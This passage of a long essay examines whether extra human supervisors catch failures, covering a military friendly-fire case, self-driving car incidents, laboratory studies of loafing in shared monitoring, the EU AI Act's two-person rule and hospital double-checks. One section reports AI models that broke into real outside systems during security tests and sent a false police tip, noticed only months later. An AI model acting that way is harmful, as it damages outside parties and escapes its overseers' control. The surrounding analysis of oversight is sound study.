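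Pilots can read too much into silence from controllers. Suppose one unknown aircraft in ten is friendly and controllers warn the pilots about 95% of the friendly ones. If the pilots hear nothing, the chance that the aircraft is friendly falls from 10% to about 0.6%. If controllers actually warn them about only 20% of friendly aircraft, the chance after the same silence is still about 8%. Pilots who assume the 95% rate when the true rate is 20% will be far too confident that the aircraft is not friendly, and might have looked more carefully if there had been no controllers at all.

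The pilots lacked information about the helicopters, while the controllers had it and did not use it, so this differs from a common-mode failure. The two groups' failures were still not independent, because the controllers' silence made the pilots' mistake more likely. The case also does not clearly show social loafing, since much of the trouble came from different beliefs about who had to do what.

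### How practice drifted from procedure

Snook also used the case to develop the idea of practical drift, in which everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure. The rules required the controller for aircraft in transit to hand each one over to the zone's controller when it entered the zone. Crews did not do this with helicopters. Helicopters usually stayed close to the border for a short time, so handing them over and taking them back probably seemed a waste of effort. The shortcut caused no trouble until two helicopters flew deep into the zone.

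Other habits had developed in the same way. Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely used the outside code within the zone and that nobody had told them it was wrong. A reorganisation in 1991 had removed the post responsible for coordinating the Army helicopters with the Air Force's planners. By April 1994, according to Leveson and colleagues, nobody from the helicopter unit had attended the weekly scheduling meeting for three to four months.

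These shortcuts are hard to spot because each one makes sense to the people who use it. A controller who keeps control of the helicopters instead of handing them over saves time, and the risk appears only when the zone's controller needs to know about them. Adding a supervisor does not help if they learn the same shortcut, and it may do harm if they assume that everyone still follows the manual.

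The task force commander did try to monitor the system. The commander often flew as a passenger in the helicopters and thought the AWACS was tracking them properly. The commander also flew F-16s, saw that the pilots' briefings included the helicopters' schedules, and wrongly assumed that all pilots received them. The head of that F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the schedules because its pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15 squadron never flew such missions and had not done the same.

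The operation's crews had also flown for over 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident. That record can rule out a very dangerous system but not a moderately dangerous one. If major accidents happened at random about once every 17,000 hours, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 50,000 hours.

The two analyses give different reasons for the failed handover. Snook traced it to a broken computer terminal, which had interfered with communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues doubt this, because controllers normally didn't hand over the helicopters even when they sat side by side. They give more weight to the separate Army and Air Force chains of command, which joined only near the top. A working terminal might have saved the helicopters if Snook is right, but on Leveson and colleagues' account it would have left the main weakness in place. The evidence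 favours Leveson and colleagues on the formal handover, although the controllers might have mentioned the helicopters in passing if they had been sitting together.

### A check that had worked a week earlier

About a week before the shootdown, a command officer on the AWACS had stopped an attack by F-15s. According to GAO, the officer overheard the pilots preparing to engage an Iraqi aircraft, determined that the aircraft was outside the no-fly zone and suspected a trap. The pilots did not respond to several instructions to stop. The officer then ordered them back to their patrol point or to base, and they returned to the patrol point.

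That evening several F-15 pilots questioned whether such officers were too cautious. The director of operations backed the officer and told the pilots' representative that the command officer's word was final. The role therefore had formal authority and the director's recent support.

The Air Force's report nevertheless quoted a former commander who said that command officers had no power to make decisions, which GAO found was wrong. The officer had the same authority in both encounters. In the earlier one, the officer had a specific reason to object and began objecting in time. In the later one, the officer believed the helicopters were Iraqi and was waiting for the pilots to ask. GAO still would not say that a direct call from the pilots would have changed the outcome. An officer who shared the pilots' mistake might have approved the attack.

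After the shootdown, commanders put the helicopters' flight times on the daily order and gave the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters. They had white stripes painted on the rotor blades to make the helicopters easier to recognise from above, and defined the AWACS crew's duties more clearly. Before any aircraft entered the zone, its crew had to get spoken confirmation that the secure identification system worked. By August 1996 the Air Force had also increased the number of AWACS crews from 28 to 40, which reduced the strain on each crew but did not put more people on each flight.

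Most of these changes gave existing supervisors better information. The radios also gave the helicopter crews a way to supervise the people who might attack them. Because commanders made so many changes at once, nobody can tell which mattered most.

One well-informed person could have prevented the shootdown by telling the pilots that the helicopters were American. But a single expert running the whole operation might easily have lost track of two helicopters in the mountains, since a typical day involved 30 to 40 fighters as well as other aircraft. The operation needed many supervisors, but it also needed someone whose job was to compare what they knew.

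### One operator in Tempe

A crash in Arizona shows what can happen when one person supervises a machine alone. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. The operator was looking at a phone until about a second before the crash.

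Until late 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, ready to take over, while the other monitored the system and recorded events. The company then gave both jobs to one person. The investigators concluded that the change placed more demands on the operator and removed a safeguard against complacency. Uber could have reviewed recordings of its operators at work but rarely did. It returned to two operators when it resumed testing.

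The job did not require rare expertise. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, so this was a lapse of attention like those in the vigilance research. A second operator might have been looking at a screen and missed Herzberg too, but would have had the whole trip to notice a colleague using a phone, which is much easier than spotting a pedestrian in the last few seconds. We cannot tell from the investigation how often a second operator would have spoken up.

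### The San Francisco blackout

Pooled supervision can fail even when everyone in the pool is alert. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections or in the road.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars may also ask a remote employee to confirm their reading of the situation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Waymo suspended its service, told cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in groups.

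The company had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. Each car did roughly what its designers intended in uncertain situations. The trouble came from many cars making requests at the same time, and it could have happened even if nothing went wrong with any individual request.

City officials questioned Waymo on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that more than 1,500 of the company's cars had stalled. In at least 63 cases people had to retrieve a car in person, and emergency workers moved at least two themselves. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

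Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency workers. City officials said that one response had taken almost an hour. A firefighter beside a stalled car could see what was wrong but might have to wait to tell the people responsible for supervising it.

Fortune quoted Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the event an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

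Much of the city's traffic would have been slow even without the driverless taxis. Police had to direct cars at some intersections, and officials were asking residents to stay at home. But a human taxi driver at a dark signal can usually decide when to go, and a thousand drivers can do so at the same time. A pool of agents saves labour by giving up this spare capacity, so the agents may be unable to answer in time even if they are as skilled as the drivers they replace.

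Stopping in a traffic lane is also a poor way to wait. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that engineers should set a minimum standard for the condition a self-driving car reaches when it cannot continue. On that view, a car still relies on someone else to make it safe if it pauses in a lane where a human driver would not.

### Why average demand is a poor guide to staffing

A simple queue shows how a well-staffed pool of agents can be overwhelmed. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once every 100 minutes on average, which produces ten requests a minute. If each request takes an agent one minute, 20 agents can handle 20 requests a minute and will be busy half the time. Standard queueing theory predicts that fewer than one request in 200 will have to wait, as long as the cars run into trouble independently.

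Suppose the lights go out and the cars make 60 requests a minute for ten minutes. The 20 agents take one minute per request, so they answer 200 of the 600 and leave 400 cars waiting. The last of these cars will wait 20 minutes for an answer. If demand then returns to ten requests a minute, the agents will need 40 minutes to clear the backlog.

The next table compares some alternatives for the same ten minutes, assuming that requests arrive evenly and that agents answer them in order.

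| Arrangement | Requests | Cars still waiting after ten minutes | Wait for the last car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 agents, one minute per answer | 600 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 40 agents, one minute per answer | 600 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 60 agents, one minute per answer | 600 | 0 | None |
| 20 agents, two minutes per answer | 600 | 500 | 50 minutes |
| 20 agents, cars ask a third as often | 200 | 0 | None |

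Sixty agents could handle the surge, but on a normal day they would be idle five-sixths of the time. This is expensive, and it brings back the problem of people with too little to do. In the example, reducing the number of requests works just as well and costs less, provided the cars act correctly in the cases they no longer send to an agent, since those cases lose a human check.

The row with two-minute answers shows how a jam can prolong itself. Agents may need longer when one stalled car is blocking another, because they have to work out which to move first. At two minutes per answer, the 20 agents can handle only ten requests a minute, which is exactly the normal demand, so the backlog would remain after the surge ended. Smith suspected a problem like this in San Francisco. Companies that are bad at sorting and assigning requests can have much longer delays than a staff shortage alone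 would cause. Smith had also seen robotaxis block one another, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car separately. Smith presented this explanation as speculation, and Waymo has not published enough detail to test it.

The usual argument for a pool of supervisors, that they will rarely all be busy at once, assumes that machines need help at unrelated times. In a blackout, many machines need help together. The same would happen in an earthquake, a flood or after a faulty software update sent to the whole fleet, and these are the times when a city most needs its roads clear.

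Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for emergency workers. At the hearing, its representatives described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. These changes reduce demand for the agents and make better use of them, which fits the cause the company described.

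It is hard to tell whether Waymo had enough remote staff during the San Francisco blackout. SFCTA noted that Waymo's representatives declined to disclose how long stalled cars had blocked traffic, the ratio of remote staff to cars, or when the company would increase its capacity. Waymo's published staffing figure covers its worldwide operation two months after the blackout, so it does not show how many agents were available to San Francisco that night. The number of requests those agents received and the time each one took would be even more useful.

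### Anthropic's investigations of its own models

AI developers have also begun to investigate failures of supervision. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The false belief that nothing outside could be harmed undermined the tests' main protection and may also have given people less reason to watch closely.

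In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported further unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one July case, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune's October article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* reported that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

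Finding an action two months later is too late to stop it, though it can help prevent another. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, this was oversight without effective control. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. If set up correctly, this restriction protects outside systems even when nobody is watching. However, the company was investigating itself, and its count includes only the incidents it found.

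### What investigators seldom see

An Air Combat Command official counted more than 130 mistakes in the Black Hawk shootdown. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes people made on each of the previous thousand days. If the usual number was 120, most of the mistakes cannot explain why the shootdown happened on this day. Investigators had no reason to examine the earlier days, and the people involved had little reason to remember them.

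Successful checks leave fewer records than failed ones. The Air Force board heard 137 witnesses but did not learn that, after the successful intervention a week earlier, fighter pilots had been ordered to obey the command officer. Someone unaware of that intervention might conclude that the command officer's role was useless. The role has one known success and one known failure, far too few cases to estimate how often it works.

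Investigators also depend on witnesses who may have reasons to protect themselves. Leveson and colleagues warn that the fighter pilots faced possible charges of negligent homicide when they testified, and that their explanations had changed in the week after the shootdown. The lead pilot had forgotten to switch on the video recorder. The Tempe investigators had recordings from inside and outside the car, so they could be much more certain about where the operator was looking than anyone can be about what the pilots saw.

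Comparing groups with lone experts by their accident reports could give the wrong result, even if the reports were perfect. Suppose lone experts face 100 dangerous faults and miss 10% of them, while groups face 2,000 and miss 1%. Investigators will write ten reports about experts and twenty about groups, although groups miss faults at a tenth of the rate. A fair comparison also requires a count of the faults that each caught.

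## Laboratory experiments on people who share a monitoring task

Laboratory experiments can provide an otherwise unavailable count of the failures that supervisors miss. Experimenters choose when the machine fails, present the same failures to people working alone and in pairs, and record each one missed. The experiments are less realistic, since the machine is a program on a screen and the supervisors are usually students.

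### Automation bias in crews of two

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, asked whether a second person protects a crew against automation bias, meaning over-reliance on an automated aid. This bias leads to omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which someone follows the aid even though other information shows that it is wrong.

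Skitka's final report to NASA details the crew experiment and another that measured automation bias in people working alone. In the solo experiment, 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events but failed to announce six out of 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it.

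The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.9 of them on average, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and the gauges could not. But over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 89 and those without it to 84. Taking the aid away would therefore have prevented the errors caused by its wrong instructions but led to more errors overall.

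In the crew experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot also watched for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's radio and navigation work. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, and adding a second crew member made no significant difference to either. If two people had erred independently at these rates, and either could have corrected the other, the pairs would have made about 0.6 omission errors and 1.8 commission errors. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a benefit that large, but it could have missed a reduction of half an error.

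Training reduced commission errors. Students told that they could check the aid's instructions made 3.84 on average, and those told that they must check them made 3.31. A third group, taught about automation bias and the errors it causes, made 2.59. Adding the word "verify" to each instruction had no effect, and nothing reduced omission errors. One plausible reason is that people can check a wrong instruction, but an omission error begins when the aid gives no alert, so there is no instruction to check.

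The experiment does not show why the co-pilots added so little because, as Cymek and colleagues point out, Skitka's team did not measure how closely each person monitored the system. A co-pilot might have relied on the pilot to monitor it, been absorbed in the multiplication, or noticed a problem and kept quiet. A companion study at NASA also found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, but it had no comparable group of pilots flying alone.

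### Why sharing can reduce effort

Psychologists first measured social loafing in physical tasks, where people clapped more quietly or pulled less hard on a rope when others joined in. It also occurs in monitoring tasks. Skitka's report cites an experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

A related idea is diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less answerable for a task because others share it. Sharing a task with a machine may also have this effect. In Skitka's solo experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and students who made errors for other reasons might have described the aid the same way.

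People can also work harder when they have a partner, for example to outdo that partner or make up for a weak one. According to the review in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), loafing is more likely when nobody can tell who did what, when the partner performs well, and when the two people's work overlaps. The last two conditions are a problem for anyone designing a backup, because a good backup is a capable person doing the same job.

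### The simulated chemical plant in Berlin

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin built a simulated control room that records what each operator checks. The operator calculates orders for chemicals, opens and closes valves to change the coolant, and supervises an automatic system that manages a series of reaction chambers. For each chamber, the system displays a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and a planned action. To check the diagnosis fully, the operator must click on two raw readings, which takes time from the other two tasks. The operator has five seconds to start checking before the display moves to the next chamber.

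Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, divided 46 people into three groups. One group worked alone, and another believed a crewmate was supervising the same system. The third group also believed this but expected feedback on their own performance. People who believed they had a crewmate and expected no feedback checked the system less than the others and were more likely to miss a surprise failure. People working alone checked so thoroughly that a pair had little room to do better, so the experiment could not show whether two people were safer than one.

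Cymek and colleagues designed their 2016 experiment to make that comparison. Thirty-six people, all but one of them students, each supervised 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes. Those with a partner met that person at the start, then sat behind a partition and were told not to talk. The experimenters also told them that only the team's result mattered, and that an error either partner caught would count for both.

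People working alone fully checked about 112 of the 144 diagnoses, or 78%. People with a partner checked about 85, or 59%. The drop of 19 percentage points is slightly larger than the 15 points Sagan had assumed for an extra guard. In the pairs, 125 diagnoses, or 87%, were checked by at least one partner.

Two people who each independently checked 78% of the diagnoses would both skip about 4.9% of them (22% × 22%). Together they would cover about 137 of the 144, 12 more than the pairs did. If each checked only 59%, they would cover about 119. The pairs did slightly better than that, so their shortfall came from each person checking less, and there is no sign that partners tended to skip the same diagnoses.

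Cymek and colleagues concluded that social loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person, because the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant. If pairs were no better than individuals, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 18% of the time. This is weak evidence that pairs are better, but it does not show that pairs and individuals perform equally well. In this sample, pairs left 40% fewer diagnoses unchecked and achieved about half the gain expected from two people checking independently. The published test also seems to treat the data as 36 separate scores, although there were fewer than 36 individuals and pairs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

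The trend over time is more worrying than the totals. People working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while people with partners checked slightly less. The pairs had a clear lead for about the first eight minutes, but most of it then disappeared. The automatic system never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many failures they caught.

### Individual feedback as a remedy

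*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) also measured how many failures people found. People who shared the task and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined score was no better than one person's. People who shared the task but expected individual feedback after the experiment checked about as much as people working alone, and as pairs they found more failures. They did so before receiving any feedback, so expecting it must have motivated them rather than taught them to check better.

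How much a 25% loss matters depends on how well people do alone. Suppose one person alone finds 60% of failures and sharing the task reduces this to 45%. Two people who miss failures independently would still find about 70% between them. But if one person alone finds 95%, sharing reduces this to about 71%, and the pair would find about 92%. When one person alone finds more than about 89% of failures, two people who loaf this much would find fewer failures than one person working alone, even if their misses are independent.

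Telling people they are accountable may not be enough. In an earlier study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. The Berlin participants expected someone to measure their individual work, which is more specific than a general reminder of responsibility. The pilots were also professionals, who may already have felt responsible.

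### Checking one after the other

The plant experiments so far had two people supervising at the same time. In a sequential check, the second person can work blind, without seeing the first person's result, or openly, seeing it. Cymek's 2024 article summarises two experiments that Cymek and Manzey published in 2022, in which people checked the quality of chemicals alongside two other jobs. When the check was blind, neither person loafed.

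When the second person could see the ratings of a very reliable partner, they checked much less but did not put the saved effort into the other work. The first person, whose work the partner could see, did not loaf. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments, so loafing reduced the benefit of a second check but did not eliminate it.

People seem to adjust to how well their partner has performed. Cymek describes a proofreading experiment in which the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after an unreliable one. In another experiment, people searched ultrasound images of copper for flaws. Telling them that the first inspector was highly experienced made no difference, apparently because they could see that the inspector had found only 66% of the flaws.

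Cymek then tested sequential checks on a harder task, and participants had no other jobs to do. They searched 320 grainy images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E and ignored the letter F. An E appeared in 32 of the images. A coloured frame warned participants who spent more than about nine seconds on an image, but they could continue searching.

The first of these experiments, which used blind checks with 60 people, found no loafing in either position in the pair. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 over the 320 images compared with 1.6 for individuals.

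The second experiment, with 57 people, used open checks. The second inspectors believed the marks they saw came from their partner, but the experimenters had scripted them. The marks were perfect for three-quarters of the session and then stopped, as if the partner had become tired or distracted. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, which was less than the first inspectors' 8.9 seconds but not significantly less than the 7.6 seconds spent by people working alone. In the final quarter, the second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone.

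The table compares pairs with individuals in three of the Berlin experiments. The middle column gives the result for two independent people who each performed as well as the average person working alone.

| Experiment and measure | One person alone | Two independent people | Actual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymek and colleagues: plant diagnoses checked | 78% | 95% | 87% |
| Cymek: targets found, blind check | 40% | 64% | 71% |
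| Cymek: targets found, open check, final quarter | 36% | 59% | 67% |

The pairs in the image searches beat the prediction for independent people, but probably not because they worked as a team. In the blind experiment, the people assigned to pairs happened to find somewhat more targets individually than those working alone. Two independent people performing at their level would have found about 73%, close to the pairs' actual 71%. In the open experiment, the researchers combined first inspectors with second inspectors who had seen scripted marks, so the "pairs" had not passed work to each other.

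Pairs also spent about twice as long on each image as individuals did. No one working alone was given twice the time, so part of the benefit may come from the extra time rather than the second person. A manager choosing between hiring another inspector and slowing down the line would need a study that compares the two.

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology, and reported that none showed two people to be better than one at detecting errors. Cymek's image results qualify that finding. The nine studies were small, so they could have found no significant difference even if a second person provided a useful benefit. Individuals in Cymek's image task also missed most of the targets, which left a second person much more to find.

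### Checking after a robot

The first checker can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The other half saw marks that they believed a robot arm had made when it inspected the boards before them. The marks, again scripted, covered every defect in the first three-quarters of the session but missed five in the last quarter. Students who saw the marks found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

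Both groups uncovered roughly 90% of each board's surface, spent about the same time searching and rated their effort equally high. The researchers suggest that students working after the robot were looking without properly taking in what they saw. If so, a manager could not detect the problem by timing the inspectors, tracking where they looked or asking them how hard they had tried.

Social loafing is only one possible explanation. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and students working after the robot had gone through three-quarters of the session with no unmarked defects to find, while students working alone had been finding defects throughout. The result is also less certain than it looks, because the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to count only differences in the predicted direction. Counting both directions would roughly double it.

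The robot and student together still found far more defects than a student alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, so if students left its correct marks in place, the team found about 94, compared with roughly 77 for a student working alone. But a person checks a reliable machine's work to catch the defects it misses, and the students became worse at catching them.

### What students in a laboratory can show

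Laboratory experiments might overstate or understate loafing. Nobody gets hurt if a student skips a reading in an imaginary chemical plant, and a professional might take more care. But students know that researchers are recording what they do, which probably makes them work harder. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* reports that the circuit-board researchers expected larger losses in long, routine shifts with little feedback. They called for tests with skilled workers in real workplaces. Their sessions lasted about 90 minutes, and the plant and image sessions lasted about an hour or less.

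The ban on talking in the 2016 experiment stopped partners from dividing the work. Each partner checked about 85 diagnoses, or roughly 169 checks per pair, which was more than enough to cover all 144 once. Instead, the partners duplicated about 44 checks and left 19 diagnoses unchecked. A pair that agreed to take alternate chambers could have checked everything with less effort, but neither partner would have caught the other's mistakes.

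Talking can also make checking less accurate. Brennan and Enns (2014), in *When two heads are better than one*, used a visual counting task to separate the benefit of interacting from the benefit of having two independent attempts. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) applied a similar distinction to supervision in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*. They asked 198 people, working in pairs, to spot misrouted trains during a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together, and interruptions made no measurable difference. The experiment did not test whether either method was better than one person working alone.

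None of these experiments compared a group of beginners with an expert. The people working alone had the same training as those in pairs, usually a few minutes of practice. The experiments therefore show what a second person of similar skill adds, which helps in deciding whether to assign two people to a task. They cannot show whether two students could replace an experienced plant operator, who might recognise a false diagnosis without opening the readings.

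### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require a two-person check of remote biometric identification, for example when a camera system matches a face in a crowd to a database. Under the fifth paragraph of *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. National or EU law can waive the rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. The article applies to these systems from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

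Both people must confirm a match, so either person can stop a wrong match. This rule guards against commission errors, which Skitka's two-person crews made as often as individuals did. It does not help when the system fails to recognise someone.

The word "separately" seems to rule out two colleagues checking the screen together, and the rail experiment supports that choice. But the article does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's verdict. *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), an explanatory passage in the same law, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. Under the recital, the checks should not cause "unnecessary burden or delays", and recording them automatically in the system's logs could be enough. An organisation might therefore use an open sequential check, the arrangement in which the second person loafed in the 2022 experiment.

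This choice could greatly affect how many wrong matches get through. Suppose each reviewer alone would accept 20% of wrong matches. If the two decide independently, they will both accept only 4%. If the second reviewer copies the first half of the time and decides independently the other half, they will both accept 12%. These rates are invented, but in either case the logs would contain two confirmations for every accepted match.

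Logs make it possible to identify who confirmed each match, which removes one condition that encourages loafing, but they do not provide the individual feedback that restored the pairs' advantage in 2018. To provide that feedback, someone would have to find out which matches were wrong and tell each reviewer how many of those they had accepted, which the article does not require.

Both reviewers also start from the same suggested match, so the system may mislead both of them. The article addresses this by requiring providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Skitka's results give this requirement some support, since teaching people about the bias reduced commission errors. However, the trained participants still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions.

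Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, with experiments, which take far more resources. For the two-person rule, a checklist could confirm that two qualified people had signed. In an experiment, an organisation could slip known wrong matches into the reviewers' work, count how many each person accepts, and give them the results. This method could be borrowed from airport security, where scanners insert pictures of fake weapons into images of real bags.

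## Hospital studies: checked medicines, pooled diagnoses and mammograms

In hospitals, the checkers are professionals, and the errors they miss can hurt patients. Nurses check one another's medicines, doctors give second opinions, and in most European countries two radiologists read each screening mammogram. Researchers have found a large benefit from some of these arrangements and no measurable benefit from others.

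### Double-checking medicines in Sydney

For decades, children's hospitals have required two nurses to check medicines. Westbrook and colleagues observed ordinary work on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016 to find out whether this prevents errors. Over 22 weeks, seven trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients.

The observers recorded the drug, the dose and how the nurse gave it, but did not see the patient's chart. A reviewer later compared these notes with the chart. The reviewer did not know which doses two nurses had checked, so could not judge those doses more leniently.

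Hospital policy required an independent check for most medicines. Each nurse had to read the order, work out the dose and inspect the syringe without telling the other what to expect. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals part of the answer, such as the drug's name.

Policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked 36 of these (1.0%) independently and 3,296 (92.5%) in the primed way. The other 231 had an incomplete check or none. The policy explained the independent method step by step and included a flow chart, so vague instructions do not explain why nurses hardly ever used it.

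The observers found 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the rest. These rates are high because the observers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except lateness, and one dose could involve several errors. After adjusting for 13 differences between the nurses, patients and circumstances, the researchers estimated that a double-check lowered the odds of an error by 11%, with a plausible range from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase.

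The study's results are therefore consistent with a small benefit, but not with the large one that independent checks should bring. If the second nurse had prevented the errors in even half of the affected doses, the odds would have fallen by more than half, which is well outside that range. The 36 independent checks were too few to show whether following the policy properly would have worked better.

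Nurses could also ask for a check when the policy did not require one, and they did for 416 of 1,577 doses. Among these 1,577 doses, observers found 29 errors per 100 checked doses and 37 per 100 unchecked ones. The adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower with a check, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the difference came from errors in the amount given.

Only seven of these voluntary checks were independent, so priming cannot fully explain why the compulsory checks did so little. A compulsory check may only need a colleague's signature, whereas a nurse who asks for help because something seems wrong gives the colleague a real question to answer. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, which fits this explanation. But nurses who ask for voluntary checks may also be more careful in general, and the study cannot separate these explanations because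 the nurses chose which doses to check.

Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Across the hospital, compulsory checks used about 133 hours of nursing time a day and cost about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year. The hospital could have spent some of that time on other safety measures.

### What other studies of double-checking found

Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012), in *Double checking the administration of medicines*, found 16 relevant studies, most of which only surveyed staff opinions, and concluded that the evidence could neither support nor refute double-checking. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, a later systematic review also found too little evidence that two checkers were better than one, partly because most studies had not recorded whether the checks were independent.

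The only clinical trial that Alsulami and colleagues found took place on three Australian wards for older patients. Two wards switched between one nurse and two halfway through the 46 weeks, and the third used two nurses throughout. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 medicines with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a useful reduction of 29%. However, the Sydney observers counted more than 700 errors per 1,000 doses. The difference probably reflects what each team counted as an error and how thoroughly it looked for them, so the trial may have missed most of the errors that a second nurse could have prevented.

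Error reports from a children's hospital in Glasgow have the same weakness as accident reports, because they do not show how many doses were given correctly with and without a double-check. Of 195 reported errors, 130 happened despite a double-check and 58 without one. If nurses had double-checked 90% of all doses, the error rate for checked doses would have been about a quarter of the rate for unchecked doses.

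Simulations avoid this problem. Westbrook and colleagues describe one in which 7 of 21 pairs of nurses assigned to double-check found planted errors, compared with 2 of 22 assigned to single-check. With so few pairs, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. Some second nurses made things worse by reassuring a colleague who was rightly worried or by hurrying them.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports on emergencies, where there is less time. The researchers recorded 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that contained the error but missed it. Requiring nurses to check more steps could have helped with some of the other 15 errors, but not with these 14.

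More specific instructions can help people catch at least some kinds of error. In a simulation in Toronto, ten nurses checked chemotherapy pumps with an old checklist and with a new one that included a specific item on the patient's identity. They caught 80% of the identity errors with the new list and 15% with the old one. The new list made no significant difference to how many pump programming errors they caught. Those errors may be harder to recognise even when nurses are looking for them.

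Staff give several reasons for checking less thoroughly than the rules require. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded wards and the lack of a second nurse. It adds that a completed record does not show that the check was independent. Some nurses in the studies that Alsulami and colleagues reviewed thought double-checking made them feel less responsible, as in social loafing, or led them to defer to someone more senior.

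### Pooling diagnoses that doctors made separately

A nurse checking a syringe usually has the same training as the colleague who filled it. Studies of diagnosis bear more directly on whether a group can replace an expert, because some compare groups of non-specialists with a specialist. They also avoid priming, since each doctor answers before seeing anyone else's answer.

*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise on written cases. Each case gives the patient's history, examination and test results, and its author supplies the correct diagnosis. The 2,069 participants each submitted a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The researchers then used a computer to combine the lists of two to nine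 people, so the members of a group never met.

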